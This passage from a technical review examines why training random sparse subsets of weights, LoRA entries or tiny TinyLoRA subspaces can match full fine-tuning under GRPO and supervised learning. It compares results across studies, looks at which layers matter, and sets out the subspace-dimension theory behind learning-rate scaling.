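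The main exception is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500. Training random entries raised its score from 43.6% to 50.2%, a gain 92% as large as full LoRA's. An instruction-tuned model may be easier to train because it already solves enough problems to earn frequent rewards. But on GSM8K, training random entries lowered the same model's score by 2.5 points, while LoRA raised it by 4.3.

The Llama runs also used five times the learning rate of the Qwen runs, and each GPU processed four answers at a time instead of one, so we can't tell whether instruction tuning made the difference. Sehanobish and Lovering saved the MATH models every 200 updates and reported the checkpoint with the best test score, which favours lucky checkpoints. On 500 questions, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about two points. Some of the smaller gains from random entries may therefore be luck, but the 6.6-point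 gain is harder to explain that way.

### Do noisy gradients explain the failure?

Sehanobish and Lovering attribute the failure to gradients that keep changing direction. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH, the cosine similarity between gradients from different training steps was 0.76 under SFT but only 0.04 under GRPO, where the gradients were almost at right angles.

Suppose every update moves a weight by the same distance. After 2,000 updates in the same direction, the weight is 2,000 steps from where it started. If each update is equally likely to go either way, the weight typically ends up only about 45 steps away (the square root of 2,000). On this account, most weights move back and forth under GRPO, and only a few move consistently in one direction. Selecting weights by gradient score picks out those few, while random selection mostly misses them.

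The next table compares this alignment with how well random entries did under GRPO. The last column is calculated from the accuracies above.

| Model and task | Alignment in SFT | Alignment under GRPO | Random entries' share of LoRA's gain under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 0.76 | 0.04 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 0.61 | −0.03 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 0.85 | −0.03 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 0.87 | 0.08 | 1% |
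| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 0.78 | −0.04 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 0.96 | 0.41 | 4% |

The last row does not fit the explanation well. Gradients were fairly consistent under GRPO, but random entries did no better there than in the other rows.

The distances that entries moved support the prediction only weakly. Under GRPO, the total squared change in the top-scoring entries was 1.4 to 2.1 times that in the same number of random entries, whereas in SFT it was less than half. This reversal is in the predicted direction, but the random entries under GRPO still moved roughly 70% to 86% as far as the top-scoring ones.

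The scores came from the supervised loss on worked answers, even for the GRPO runs, so they don't directly measure which entries get a steady push under GRPO. A score that multiplies the pretrained weights by A, and uses no gradients, brought Qwen2.5-1.5B to 34.2% on GSM8K, compared with 9.8% for random entries. Part of the advantage therefore comes from selecting places where a change has more effect, whatever the task.

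Sehanobish and Lovering also tested their account in a small artificial network. When the target required changes to many entries, random and chosen sets learned about equally well. When it depended mainly on 5% of the entries, choosing 2% of them nearly matched full LoRA, while random sets barely improved even at 50%. This confirms that selection matters if a solution depends on particular entries, but the experimenters built that dependence into the target, so the test doesn't show that mathematics problems under GRPO have such solutions.

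Batch size may explain some of the disagreement with Adewuyi and colleagues. The Qwen settings of Sehanobish and Lovering work out to eight sampled answers per update, four for each of two questions, while Adewuyi and colleagues used a batch size of 512. If a model has a 9.5% chance of answering any question correctly, all four answers will be wrong about two thirds of the time, and that question will give GRPO no training signal. With two questions per update, nearly half of the updates would have no signal.

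A larger batch also averages out noise. Suppose each gradient is a fixed signal plus independent noise. A cosine similarity of 0.04 then means that the squared length of the noise is 24 times that of the signal. A batch 64 times as large would divide this ratio by 64 and raise the similarity to

1 / (1 + 24/64) ≈ 0.73,

which is close to the value for SFT. This assumes that the original measurement used batches as small as those in training, and the calculation is impossible for the models whose similarity was slightly negative. Still, low alignment may reflect small batches as much as reinforcement learning itself. Small batches can't be the whole reason for the failure, because chosen entries and full LoRA learned from them.

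### Learning from 13 numbers

If reinforcement learning needed hundreds of thousands of trainable numbers, the results of Morris and colleagues would be impossible. Their method, TinyLoRA, trained only 13 numbers and brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K. It doesn't select weights. It changes each weight matrix W according to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from a singular value decomposition of W, which splits the matrix into pairs of input and output directions and gives the strength of each pair. TinyLoRA keeps only the strongest pairs, two in the main experiments. Each P is a fixed random matrix, here two by two, and training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ.

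Suppose the two strengths are 10 and 5, the one trainable number is v = 0.1, and its random matrix has rows (0.5, −1) and (0.2, 0.8). Multiplying each row by v and by the corresponding strength gives a change with rows (0.5, −1) and (0.1, 0.4). Before training, an input of size 1 along the first input direction produced an output of 10 along the first output direction. Now it produces 10.5 along the first and 0.1 along the second. Changing v can only scale all four entries of the change by the same factor.

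Several matrices can share the same trainable numbers, and if all layers share them, a single number can adjust the whole model. A total of 13 trainable numbers is consistent with up to 16 of the model's 196 matrices sharing each one.

TinyLoRA is therefore only partly random. The mixing is random, but the directions it mixes are the ones the pretrained matrix amplifies most. Its success does not show that 13 directions drawn at random from the space of all weights would be enough.

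Morris and colleagues report a starting score of 76% on GSM8K. GRPO raised it to 91% with 13 trained parameters and 95% with 120, while SFT reached only 83% and 84% at the same sizes. They tried seven learning rates at each size and averaged three runs. They suggest that SFT needs more capacity because it has to fit every word of an example solution, including details that don't affect whether the answer is right. In GRPO, only the score separates good answers from bad ones, and it carries at most one bit per answer.

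The size of the improvement is uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives the untrained model 88.2% on GSM8K. Against that baseline, 91% is a gain of only about three points, and the SFT models scored below the untrained model. That table, which includes reference scores from earlier work, also covers harder tests. The average across six benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when training 13 numbers, to 53.2% with 196, and to 55.2% with full fine-tuning. Training 13 numbers therefore produced about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning.

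Smaller models benefited less. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, training 16 numbers gave 29% of the gain from full fine-tuning. The Llama models needed roughly ten times as many numbers as Qwen models to perform as well, and hardly improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They also suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs, and that training mainly changes its style, for example by making it write longer solutions.

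### TinyLoRA in other model families

In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (October 2026) tested TinyLoRA on ten models from four families. All adapted matrices shared the same trainable numbers, and each result with four or fewer trainable numbers combined eight random draws. The table shows how many percentage points GRPO added to GSM8K accuracy when the models sampled their answers.

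| Base model | Untrained | Gain with 1 number | Gain with 4 | Gain with 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.9 | +4.3 | +6.9 | +12.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 | +0.3 | +1.4 | +2.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 1.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

Only Qwen improved substantially. In the other three models, training up to four numbers added no more than 1.9 points on either GSM8K or MATH-500.

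GRPO might have missed good settings of the few trainable numbers because its gradients are noisy, so Kulkarni and colleagues checked with Bayesian optimization, which needs no gradients. This method tries a setting, scores the resulting model on 256 problems, and uses all the scores so far to choose the next setting. The search covered roughly the range that GRPO could have reached.

In Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek, the search did about as well as GRPO with up to four numbers, which suggests that random subspaces this small contained little room for improvement in those models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the search with two numbers gained 7.1 points on MATH-500, while GRPO gained 2.2. GRPO can therefore miss a better solution in the subspace, but this does not explain the poor results in the other families.

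Even in Qwen, most of the improvement seems to come from making the model more consistent. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B solves 64.0% of MATH-500 when it always picks the most likely next token (greedy decoding), but only 43.5% when it samples tokens according to their probabilities. Training 64 numbers with GRPO raised the sampled score by 14.4 points, to 57.9%, and the greedy score by only 4.0 points. The sampled score was still below the untrained model's greedy score. Training a few numbers could produce much of this gain by concentrating probability on answers the model was already likely to give. Llama-3.1-8B had a similar gap between the two scores on GSM8K, but training hardly narrowed it.

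The results also raise doubts about the large gains in Qwen's instruction-tuned model. Morris and colleagues reported a 10-point gain on MATH-500 from training 13 numbers. Kulkarni and colleagues found that even ordinary LoRA added only 2.9 points to the instruction-tuned model's sampled score. The two teams used different evaluation settings, including a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer in the later work, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the gain depends on how the model is prompted and scored before this training.

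### Too few entries, or the wrong ones?

The experiments differ in nearly everything that could affect the outcome:

| Study | Numbers trained | What each number changes | Models | Learning-rate search | Result under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adewuyi and colleagues | 4,000 to 15 million | One weight | Qwen, two base and one instruct, up to 1.5B | Yes, at each density | Equal to full training at densities of 0.05% or more |
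| Sehanobish and Lovering, Qwen | 1,000 to 50,000 | One row of a matrix | Base, 1.5B to 7B | None reported, but varied the adapter's scale | 1% to 8% of LoRA's gain |
| Sehanobish and Lovering, Llama | 50,000 | One row of a matrix | Instruct, 3B and 8B | None reported | From a small loss to 92% of LoRA's gain |
| Morris and colleagues | 13 | The two strongest directions in several matrices | Qwen instruct, 7B | Seven rates | About two thirds of the full gain |
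| Kulkarni and colleagues | 1 to 4 | The two strongest directions in every adapted matrix | Base, 7B to 8B, four families | Rate set by a formula | Clear gains in Qwen, little in the others |

The two experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B offer the most direct comparison. Adewuyi and colleagues succeeded with 770,000 random weights but saw performance drop sharply at 150,000. Sehanobish and Lovering trained at most 10,000 random entries in this model, and at most 50,000 in any model under GRPO. All their random sets were smaller than those that worked for Adewuyi and colleagues. Judging by the mask experiments, we would have expected 10,000 isolated weights to fail.

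Changing one entry of B shifts a whole row of the weight matrix rather than a single weight. Each row in this model has at least 1,536 weights, so training 10,000 entries changes about 15 million weights, as many as a 1% mask does. But the weights in a row can move only in fixed proportions, so training can make only 10,000 independent adjustments.

No single threshold applies to every method, because the number of trained parameters needed depends on how much each one can change the model's answers. TinyLoRA works in Qwen with 13 parameters, and 1,000 well-chosen weights were enough for Qwen2.5-3B. A threshold of about 200,000 is plausible for randomly chosen weights in these small Qwen models, but not for reinforcement learning in general.

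Supervised results from Sehanobish and Lovering support this interpretation. They trained random entries of B in Qwen2.5-1.5B on OpenHermes, another collection of instructions. The average score was 55.6% with 1,000 entries, 58.3% with 10,000 and 61.6% with 100,000, and it reached full LoRA's 62.6% only with 500,000. Matching full LoRA may therefore take hundreds of thousands of random entries even when the gradients are steady.

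Random entries can also fail under SFT. With 5,000 of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 9.5% to 13.2%, while the two gradient-based selections reached 62.2% and 64.3%. This nearly matches the model's failure on the same task under GRPO, even though its SFT gradients had an alignment of 0.87. In Qwen3-4B, however, 5,000 random entries raised accuracy from 37.6% to 78.2%, close to the 79.1% for the best chosen set. The model and the number of entries seem to matter at least as much as the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning.

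Too low a learning rate is another possible cause. All the GRPO runs on Qwen used 0.000001, the rate that Adewuyi and colleagues used for full training. They used a rate 10,000 times as high when they trained 15,000 masked weights.

Sehanobish and Lovering partly covered this by varying α, which sets the scale of the adapter. With α included, the adapted matrix is

W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where r is the adapter's rank. AdamW's steps barely depend on the size of the gradient, so multiplying α by 128 has nearly the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 128. They tried values of α from 32 to 4,096 with between 1,000 and 10,000 random entries. At rank 32, this corresponds to learning rates from 0.000001 to about 0.00013. GSM8K accuracy stayed between 9.3% and 9.8% in the 1.5-billion-weight model and between 61.9% and 62.3% in the 3-billion-weight one.

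The top of this range is far below the 0.01 that Adewuyi and colleagues used for 15,000 weights. The difference matters less than it seems to, because Sehanobish and Lovering trained for 20 times as many updates and each entry changes a whole row. Their check makes a low learning rate a less likely explanation but does not rule it out. They report no such check for the random sets of 50,000 entries in the larger models.

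The scale, α, also complicates the comparison with supervised fine-tuning. In the GRPO experiments on Qwen, random and chosen sets had the same α. In the main supervised comparison, α was 1,024 for the chosen sets and only 32 for the random sets, so the chosen entries took effective steps 32 times as long. This difference may account for some of the chosen sets' small advantage after instruction tuning. If the random entries in the supervised GSM8K test also had the smaller α, that could help explain why they failed there.

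These explanations could be tested by training between 10,000 and a million random entries of B in Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO, using large batches and tuning the learning rate for each subset size. If accuracy rose to LoRA's level at a few hundred thousand entries, the original random sets were too small. If it stayed near the untrained score, the choice of entries would matter, not just their number.

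## Does it matter which layers the random weights come from?

A random mask scattered over a whole model leaves some weights trainable in every large matrix of every layer. The success of such masks shows that individual weights can substitute for one another, but not that layers can, because no layer is left out.

Suppose that in the six-weight model, weights 1 to 3 form one layer and weights 4 to 6 form another. Suppose also that fine-tuning works with any mask that frees one weight in each layer, but always fails with a mask that frees weights in only one layer. Masks spread across all the layers could then succeed every time, even if every layer were necessary.

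The masks of Adewuyi and colleagues are of this kind, since they select the same share of weights from each matrix. The smallest matrices in Qwen2.5-1.5B have 393,216 weights, so each gets 3,932 trainable weights at a density of 1% and still gets three at 0.001%. Only short vectors end up with no trainable weights, such as the 1,536 scaling weights of a normalization step at a density of 0.05%.

Xu and Zhang left out some modules, meaning matrices with a particular role in a layer. Their masks for OPT covered only the query and value matrices, so the other matrices didn't need to change for the tasks they tested. In their image experiments, the masks covered only the feed-forward matrices. Those experiments used a different model and different tasks, so the two results don't show that attention and feed-forward weights are interchangeable for any one task. The masks reached every layer in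 both cases.

### Scattered weights and whole columns

Xu and Zhang also tried masks that free weights along the columns of a matrix instead of scattering them. In the usual layout, a column holds all the weights that multiply one incoming signal. They searched the same learning rates for both kinds of mask. The table gives the average score over their eleven tasks.

| Density | OPT-125M, scattered | OPT-125M, columns | OPT-1.3B, scattered | OPT-1.3B, columns | OPT-13B, scattered | OPT-13B, columns |
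|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62.46 | 62.79 | 70.73 | 71.14 | 75.49 | 75.76 |
| 0.1% | 62.06 | 61.24 | 70.88 | 68.87 | 75.83 | 74.90 |
| 0.01% | 60.59 | 58.16 | 70.34 | 67.59 | 76.06 | 73.73 |
| 0.001% | 57.03 | 55.25 | 66.68 | 65.90 | 75.15 | 71.47 |

Columns are slightly ahead at 5% but fall behind as the masks get sparser. Xu and Zhang conclude that the even spread of a random mask may matter.

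The effect is less general than it looks from the averages. Three tasks (CB, BoolQ and MultiRC) account for 94% of OPT-13B's average gap of 3.7 points at the lowest density, and CB scores are very noisy. The column masks did better on SQuAD (87.6 against 86.0) and DROP (34.2 against 32.6), where the model has to write an answer.

The low-density comparison may also mix the effect of which layers are trained with the effect of how the trainable weights are arranged within each matrix. At 0.001% density, OPT-13B has about 130,000 trainable weights. A column has 5,120 weights, so these fill only about 25 columns, but the model has 80 query and value matrices. The column mask must therefore either leave most of these matrices frozen or free only part of a column in each. In the first case, its lower score could come from leaving whole layers untrained. In the second, the trainable weights in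 each matrix act on only one input dimension, whereas 1,600 scattered weights would act on nearly 1,400.

Training a regular pattern of weights is not harmful in itself. The biases form an even more regular pattern than columns do, but they are spread across every layer. In OPT-13B, training only the biases (0.014% of the weights) averaged 76.66, compared with 76.06 for a scattered mask that trained 0.01%.

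*SliceFine* (2025) argues that position inside a matrix hardly matters. In its theory, training any sufficiently wide slice (a block of rows or columns) of a pretrained matrix improves the model on a new task if two conditions hold. Different slices must have similar spectra, which roughly means that no slice amplifies signals much more or less than the others, and the frozen network's internal signals must already contain most of the information the task needs. For a single slice, the paper claims only that training helps. Its claim to match full fine-tuning is about a set of slices across several layers, so it does not imply that one layer can replace another.

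### Training only the first or the last layer

Adewuyi and colleagues compared training through a scattered 1% mask with training only the first layer or only the last. Under reinforcement learning, the scattered mask did better for every model and task they tried.

They describe this as a comparison at a fixed budget, but a whole layer is larger than that budget. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a layer has about 47 million weights, or 3% of the model, while a 1% mask trains 15 million. The ratio is the same in the 0.5-billion-weight model. Either the single layers had three times as many trainable weights as the mask, or only about a third of each layer was trainable. A shortage of trainable weights can't explain why the single layers did worse in either case.

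The comparison used only one random mask (seed 0). Other masks would probably have done about as well, since nearly all of the 20 masks in the main experiment matched full training. The single-layer results are less certain, because a whole layer may need a different learning rate than a scattered mask does, and a middle layer might do better than one at either end of the network.

### Where the highest-scoring entries fall

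Sehanobish and Lovering used gradient scores to select entries from anywhere in the adapter's B matrices. The selected entries were concentrated in a few places.

Each layer of these models has seven large matrices. In attention, the query and key matrices determine which tokens to draw information from, the value matrix determines what to take from them, and the output matrix adds the result to the signal passed between layers. In the feed-forward part, the gate and up matrices expand the signal, and the down matrix shrinks it back to its original size and adds the result to the signal passed between layers. The table shows what percentage of the 10,000 entries with the highest mean gradient fell in each type of matrix in Qwen2.5, rounded to whole numbers.

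| Matrix | Share of all entries in B | 3B, MATH | 3B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH | 7B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 24 | 29 | 21 | 39 |
| Output | 7 | 11 | 2 | 60 | 38 |
| Query and key | 8 | 9 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Gate and up | 77 | 37 | 44 | 16 | 19 |
| Down | 7 | 19 | 14 | under 1 | under 1 |

A random draw of 10,000 entries would put fewer than 100 in the value matrices, while these selections put more than 2,000 there. The output matrices are also strongly overrepresented in the larger model, but on GSM8K the smaller model has fewer selected entries there than a random draw would give.

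The selected entries are also concentrated in the early layers. Sehanobish and Lovering repeated the selection for the Alpaca instruction dataset with different random A matrices. Layers 0 to 4, which make up only 14% to 18% of each model's layers, held 72% of the selected entries in Qwen2.5-3B and 97% to 99% in three other models. These shares varied by only a few points between A matrices, although the exact entries selected depend heavily on A.

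The location of the selected entries depends more on the model than on the task. In Qwen2.5-7B, the value and output matrices held 77% to 83% of the selected entries, whether the data were mathematics problems or general instructions. In Llama-3.2-3B, the down matrices held 91.5%. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B had only 18% of its selected entries in early layers, about the share that a random draw would put in five of its 28 layers. If the selection showed where mathematical skill is located, we would expect it to change more between mathematics and general instructions.

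A more likely explanation is that the scores select weights where a change has a large effect. Gradients in the gate and up matrices kept a consistent sign across examples about as often as those in the value and output matrices, but the scores selected far fewer weights from the gate and up matrices. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the average gradient was three to four times as large in the value matrices as in the gate and up matrices.

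Sehanobish and Lovering also tested whether an ordinary LoRA adapter relies on the entries with high Fisher scores. They trained the adapter in full, then set some entries of B to zero. Zeroing the highest-scoring entries lowered accuracy more than zeroing the same number of random ones. The largest gap was 12.2 points, for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, where the whole adapter had added 21.6 points. But most of the random entries would have been in the gate and up matrices, so the gap could reflect the type of matrix or the layer rather than the particular entries.

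In the base models, 70% to 95% of the entries selected by mean gradient were in the first three layers, and training all the selected entries under GRPO roughly matched full LoRA. This is compatible with the poor results from training only the first layer, because the remaining 5% to 30% may be essential. In the two-layer version of the six-weight model, training succeeds only if a weight in the second layer is trainable, and one such weight is enough.

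### Adapters in a quarter of the layers

A more direct test is to confine training to one part of the network. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, trained LoRA adapters in all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B or in only eight early, middle or late layers. They taught the model five kinds of invented material:

- **Words:** a made-up name for a familiar thing, such as "daxel" for a bird.
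- **Facts:** for example, the capital of a fictional country.
- **Rules:** when to take an action, such as asking for a missing email recipient.
- **Causes:** what happens when someone opens a certain valve, for example.
- **Procedures:** whether all the required steps are complete.

Each kind had 25 items, with eight or ten training examples per item. The researchers ran every experiment with three seeds and measured acquisition (accuracy on direct and reworded questions), transfer (accuracy in new contexts) and boundedness (accuracy on similar cases where the new material does not apply).

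The next table shows how much worse the model did, in percentage points, when the adapter was in a poorly suited group of layers. The main experiment used rank 8. One control raised the rank to 32, which gave each group of eight layers as many adapter parameters as the original 32-layer adapter. Another included a second set of rank-8 runs.

| Material and measure | Layers compared | Main experiment | Rank 32 | Second rank-8 runs | Range over five models |
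|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, acquisition | Early minus late | 20.9 | 18.3 | 20.8 | −47.7 to 20.8 |
| Facts, transfer | Late minus early | 42.7 | 43.5 | 48.7 | 7.8 to 63.3 |
| Rules, boundedness | Middle minus late | 21.6 | 23.8 | 24.9 | 10.0 to 25.1 |
| Causes, transfer | Middle minus early | 12.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.0 to 16.2 |
| Procedures, transfer | Middle minus early | 28.7 | 16.5 | 22.2 | 1.3 to 32.4 |

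Performance on facts suffered most. With the adapter in the early layers, the model scored 20.4% on transfer, barely above its 15.3% before training. Quadrupling the adapter's rank did not help, so the low score was due to the adapter's location rather than its number of parameters.

Which layers work best also depends on the measure. For words, early layers scored 34.3 points higher than late layers on boundedness but 14.4 points lower on transfer.

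Some of the other results are unstable. The two sets of rank-8 runs appear to use the same set-up for the eight-layer adapters, but boundedness for procedures with early layers was 44.0% in one and 11.1% in the other. For words, transfer with early layers was 40.6% and 64.2%. Three seeds are too few to measure such variable effects reliably. The disadvantage of early layers for causes also nearly disappeared in both controls.

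The controls also compare an adapter spread over all the layers with one that has the same number of parameters but is concentrated in eight layers. This table gives transfer accuracy in percent, using the best of the three groups of layers in each case.

| Material | All layers, rank 2 | Best eight layers, rank 8 | All layers, rank 8 | Best eight layers, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 52.9 | 64.2 | 76.4 | 59.8 |
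| Facts | 86.0 | 65.1 | 82.9 | 62.4 |
| Rules | 92.0 | 92.0 | 92.9 | 92.7 |
| Causes | 73.3 | 65.6 | 75.8 | 64.0 |
| Procedures | 69.8 | 65.3 | 64.4 | 60.9 |

Spreading the adapter across more layers raised scores on facts by about 20 points, even though the comparison favoured the concentrated adapters by picking their best layer group after seeing the results. Spreading made no difference for rules, so eight well-placed layers were enough. For words, it helped at one size and hurt at the other.

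The pattern also varies between models. Ramnauth and Scassellati found that the model accounted for 34% of the variation in their results and the kind of material for 25%. Some of the difference between models may arise because they trained every model on the number of examples they had chosen for Llama. Still, Qwen2.5-14B learned words far better with late layers than with early ones, the reverse of the other four models.

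These experiments don't contradict the success of random masks, because random masks include weights from every layer. They also train models on invented material, whereas most random-mask experiments use tasks that draw largely on abilities a pretrained model already has. The choice of layers may matter less for eliciting an ability than for teaching a new fact, but testing this would require training the same groups of layers on both kinds of task.

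### How precise can a claim about location be?

The results support claims at different scales:

| Result | Most precise claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Scattered masks match full training | No particular weight is necessary; layers may still be |
| Column masks do worse at low densities | Spreading weights out may help; no particular column is known to matter |
| Masks in query and value matrices match full fine-tuning | For those tasks, the other matrices can stay frozen |
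| High-scoring entries cluster in certain matrices and layers | In a given model, changes there have a large effect at the start of training |
| Training only the first or last layer does worse than a scattered mask | Neither layer alone was an adequate substitute in those runs |
| Facts transfer poorly from early-layer adapters | For new facts, early layers are a poor place to train, though how poor depends on the model |

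The layers where training works may not be the layers where its effects appear. Sehanobish and Lovering converted the signal at each layer into predicted tokens and compared the models before and after GRPO. Most of the selected entries were in early layers, but the predictions changed most in late ones. A small change near the input can alter everything the later layers compute, even if their own weights stay the same.

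## Why can a random subset stand in for the whole network?

If a low loss depends on only a few combinations of the weights, many different changes to the weights can achieve it, and training a small random set of weights or directions can usually produce at least one of them. The mathematics of this idea explains much of what the experiments found, including why sparse masks need very high learning rates, but it is worse at predicting how sparse a mask can be before it fails.

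### Lines, planes and higher dimensions

Suppose a model has only three weights, so each setting of the weights is a point in three-dimensional space. Training starts at one point and can move only along a random straight line through it. If the task sets one condition on the weights, the solutions form a plane. The random line will meet this plane unless the two are exactly parallel, which almost never happens by chance. If the task sets two conditions, the solutions form a line. A random line through the starting point will almost surely miss the solution line, but a random plane through that point will cross it. With three conditions there is a single solution, and only a search in all three dimensions will find it.

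The same count works in higher dimensions. If solutions must satisfy r conditions, a random d-dimensional slice generally meets the set of solutions once d is at least r. Araya and colleagues proved that, for flat sets, the probability that they meet jumps from zero to one at d = r.

They also proved that when the solutions form several separate sets, the number of random directions needed is no higher than for the easiest set. This applies to a large network that can solve a task in many different ways. Stretching the weight space along some of its axes doesn't change the number, and for exact solutions, neither does how steeply the loss rises around them.

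Real networks are harder to analyse because their solutions form curved sets. Araya and colleagues obtained only an upper bound for deep networks with the common ReLU activation, because a lower bound would require a full description of the solutions, which nobody has. The slices they analyse also pass through random points instead of a pretrained model, so the results don't account for what pretraining contributes.

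### How large does the low-loss region look from the start?

In practice, training only needs to make the loss low enough, so the target is a region with some thickness. Whether a random slice meets that region depends on how large it looks from the starting weights. Larsen and colleagues (2021) worked out this dependence, and Cheng and colleagues summarize and extend their analysis.

Imagine a sphere around the starting weights, and mark every direction on it that leads to the low-loss region. The larger the marked part, the fewer random directions training needs. To measure its size, draw a vector of D random numbers from a normal distribution, find the marked direction that agrees best with it, and record the agreement (the dot product). The average over many draws is the Gaussian width w of the marked part. Larsen and colleagues call w² the local angular dimension, and the threshold lies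 at about

d ≈ D − w².

If only r directions matter and the region is unbounded in the others, w² is about D − r, so the threshold is again about r. The proof uses Gordon's "escape through a mesh" theorem, which bounds the probability that a random subspace misses a given part of a sphere.

If the low-loss region is instead a compact ball of radius ρ whose centre is a distance L away, Cheng and colleagues show that the threshold is about D(1 − ρ²/L²). Even if the radius is half the distance, a random slice needs 75% of all the dimensions. So when a few thousand random directions are enough for a real model, its low-loss region must extend far in nearly every direction. Cheng and colleagues cite studies that commonly find this shape in trained networks, with a few steep directions and many nearly flat ones.

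If the region is convex and the loss is locally quadratic, a theorem guarantees that a random slice has at least a 95% chance of meeting the region once d exceeds the threshold by about 5.9√D. For a model with D = 350 million weights, that margin is about 110,000 directions, so the theorem can't guarantee that a few hundred directions are enough, even where experiments show that they are. The real transition may be much sharper than the theorem guarantees, as it is for flat sets, which need no margin.

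The main addition by Cheng and colleagues concerns the route to the solution. For a quadratic loss, Larsen and colleagues had estimated the threshold from the curvature and the distance to the solution. Cheng and colleagues also take into account which way the solution lies. Let λᵢ be the curvature along direction i, and Δᵢ the distance to the solution along that direction. The number of random directions d determines a number κ through

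d = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ),

and the best point in a typical random slice then exceeds the minimum loss by about

½ Σ κλᵢΔᵢ² / (λᵢ + κ).

A larger d gives a smaller κ, and so a lower loss.

Suppose the curvature is 100 along ten directions, 0.01 along a thousand others and zero along the rest. The solution is one unit from the starting point, and training must bring the loss within 0.5 of its minimum. If the solution lies along one of the steep directions, the loss starts 50 above the minimum, and training needs 20 random directions. If it lies along a gentle one, the loss starts only 0.005 above the minimum, which is already close enough, so no training is needed. The earlier estimate, which uses only the distance, gives 20 in both cases.

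The steep case needs 20 random directions, although only ten directions are steep, because correcting the steep directions within a random slice also moves the weights along the thousand gentle ones, which adds a little loss. With more random directions to combine, training can find a correction that adds less loss.

Cheng and colleagues report that the new formula closely tracked the measured thresholds on quadratic problems, including ones with curvature taken from trained networks. But using the formula in advance requires an estimate of where the solution lies, which they suggest getting from a trial run or a related task.

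### How far must the trainable weights move?

A mask is also a slice, and the calculation below shows what is lost by training only a few weights. This calculation does not appear in this form in any of the papers discussed here, though it uses the same ingredients as their proofs.

Let V be a D × r matrix whose orthonormal columns are the r important directions, and let c be the vector of distances the model must move along them. An update Δ solves the task if VᵀΔ = c. When every weight can change, the smallest such update is Vc, which has length |c|.

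Now suppose only k weights can change, and let V_S be the k rows of V that belong to them. Their update δ must satisfy V_Sᵀδ = c. The smallest solution is

δ = V_S (V_SᵀV_S)⁻¹ c.

For the whole network, VᵀV is the identity matrix, and each of the D weights contributes one term to it. If the important directions spread evenly over the weights, a large enough random set of k weights contributes about k/D of the total, so V_SᵀV_S ≈ (k/D)I. Substituting this gives

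δ ≈ (D/k) V_S c  and  |δ| ≈ √(D/k) |c|.

V_S c is the change that the same k weights would make in the full update. Each trainable weight therefore has to move about D/k times as far as it would in the full update. The whole update is only √(D/k) times as long as the full one, because fewer weights contribute to it. When 1% of the weights are trainable, these factors are 100 and 10.

The six-weight model fits the formula exactly. If the mask frees one weight in each half, each free weight moves by 1 instead of 1/3, and the total length of the update is √3 times as large. If both free weights are in the same half, V_SᵀV_S has no inverse and the task has no solution.

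With AdamW and the same number of steps, the best learning rate should therefore rise in proportion to D/k. The next table compares this prediction with the rates Adewuyi and colleagues used in reinforcement learning, and with the best rates Xu and Zhang found for Llama 2 on the sentiment task SST-2. Each entry is a multiple of the rate for full training, which was 0.000001 in all three cases.

| Density | Predicted (D/k) | Reinforcement learning, Qwen 0.5B | Reinforcement learning, Qwen 1.5B | Supervised, Llama 2 7B |
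|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.05% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | – |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |

Down to a density of 0.05%, every learning rate is within a factor of two of the prediction, which is about as close as a coarse search can get. In reinforcement learning, the prediction stops holding at 0.01%, the density at which the masks also stop working well. Full training at a rate of 0.000001 moves a weight by at most about 0.0001 over 100 updates. The rate predicted for a density of 0.01% is 10,000 times higher, so it could move a weight by up to about 1. The largest weights that Subramanian and colleagues found in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B are about 1.2. The prediction assumes that the important directions stay the same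 as the weights move, and changes this large could easily make that assumption false.

But large changes can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 2 follows the prediction down to 0.01% and still scores well on SST-2. At that density it has about 700,000 trainable weights, compared with 49,000 and 150,000 in the Qwen models. Llama's other tasks fit less well. On RTE, the best learning rate for full fine-tuning was ten times as high, so the multiples of that rate were a tenth as large down to 0.01%.

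### How much does a mask reduce the curvature?

Training stays stable at these high rates because masks reduce the curvature of the loss. Xu and Zhang prove how large this reduction is for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. When there are many more features than training examples and the random mask has density p, each eigenvalue of the masked problem, which gives the curvature along one direction, is close to p times the corresponding eigenvalue of the full problem.

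If a 1% mask reduces the eigenvalues to a hundredth of their size, the highest stable learning rate rises a hundredfold. Each trainable weight also has to move further by the same factor, D/k. As the mask gets sparser, the lowest learning rate that moves the weights far enough and the highest one that stays stable should therefore rise together. This means we can't tell from the match in the table which of the two limits determines the best rate.

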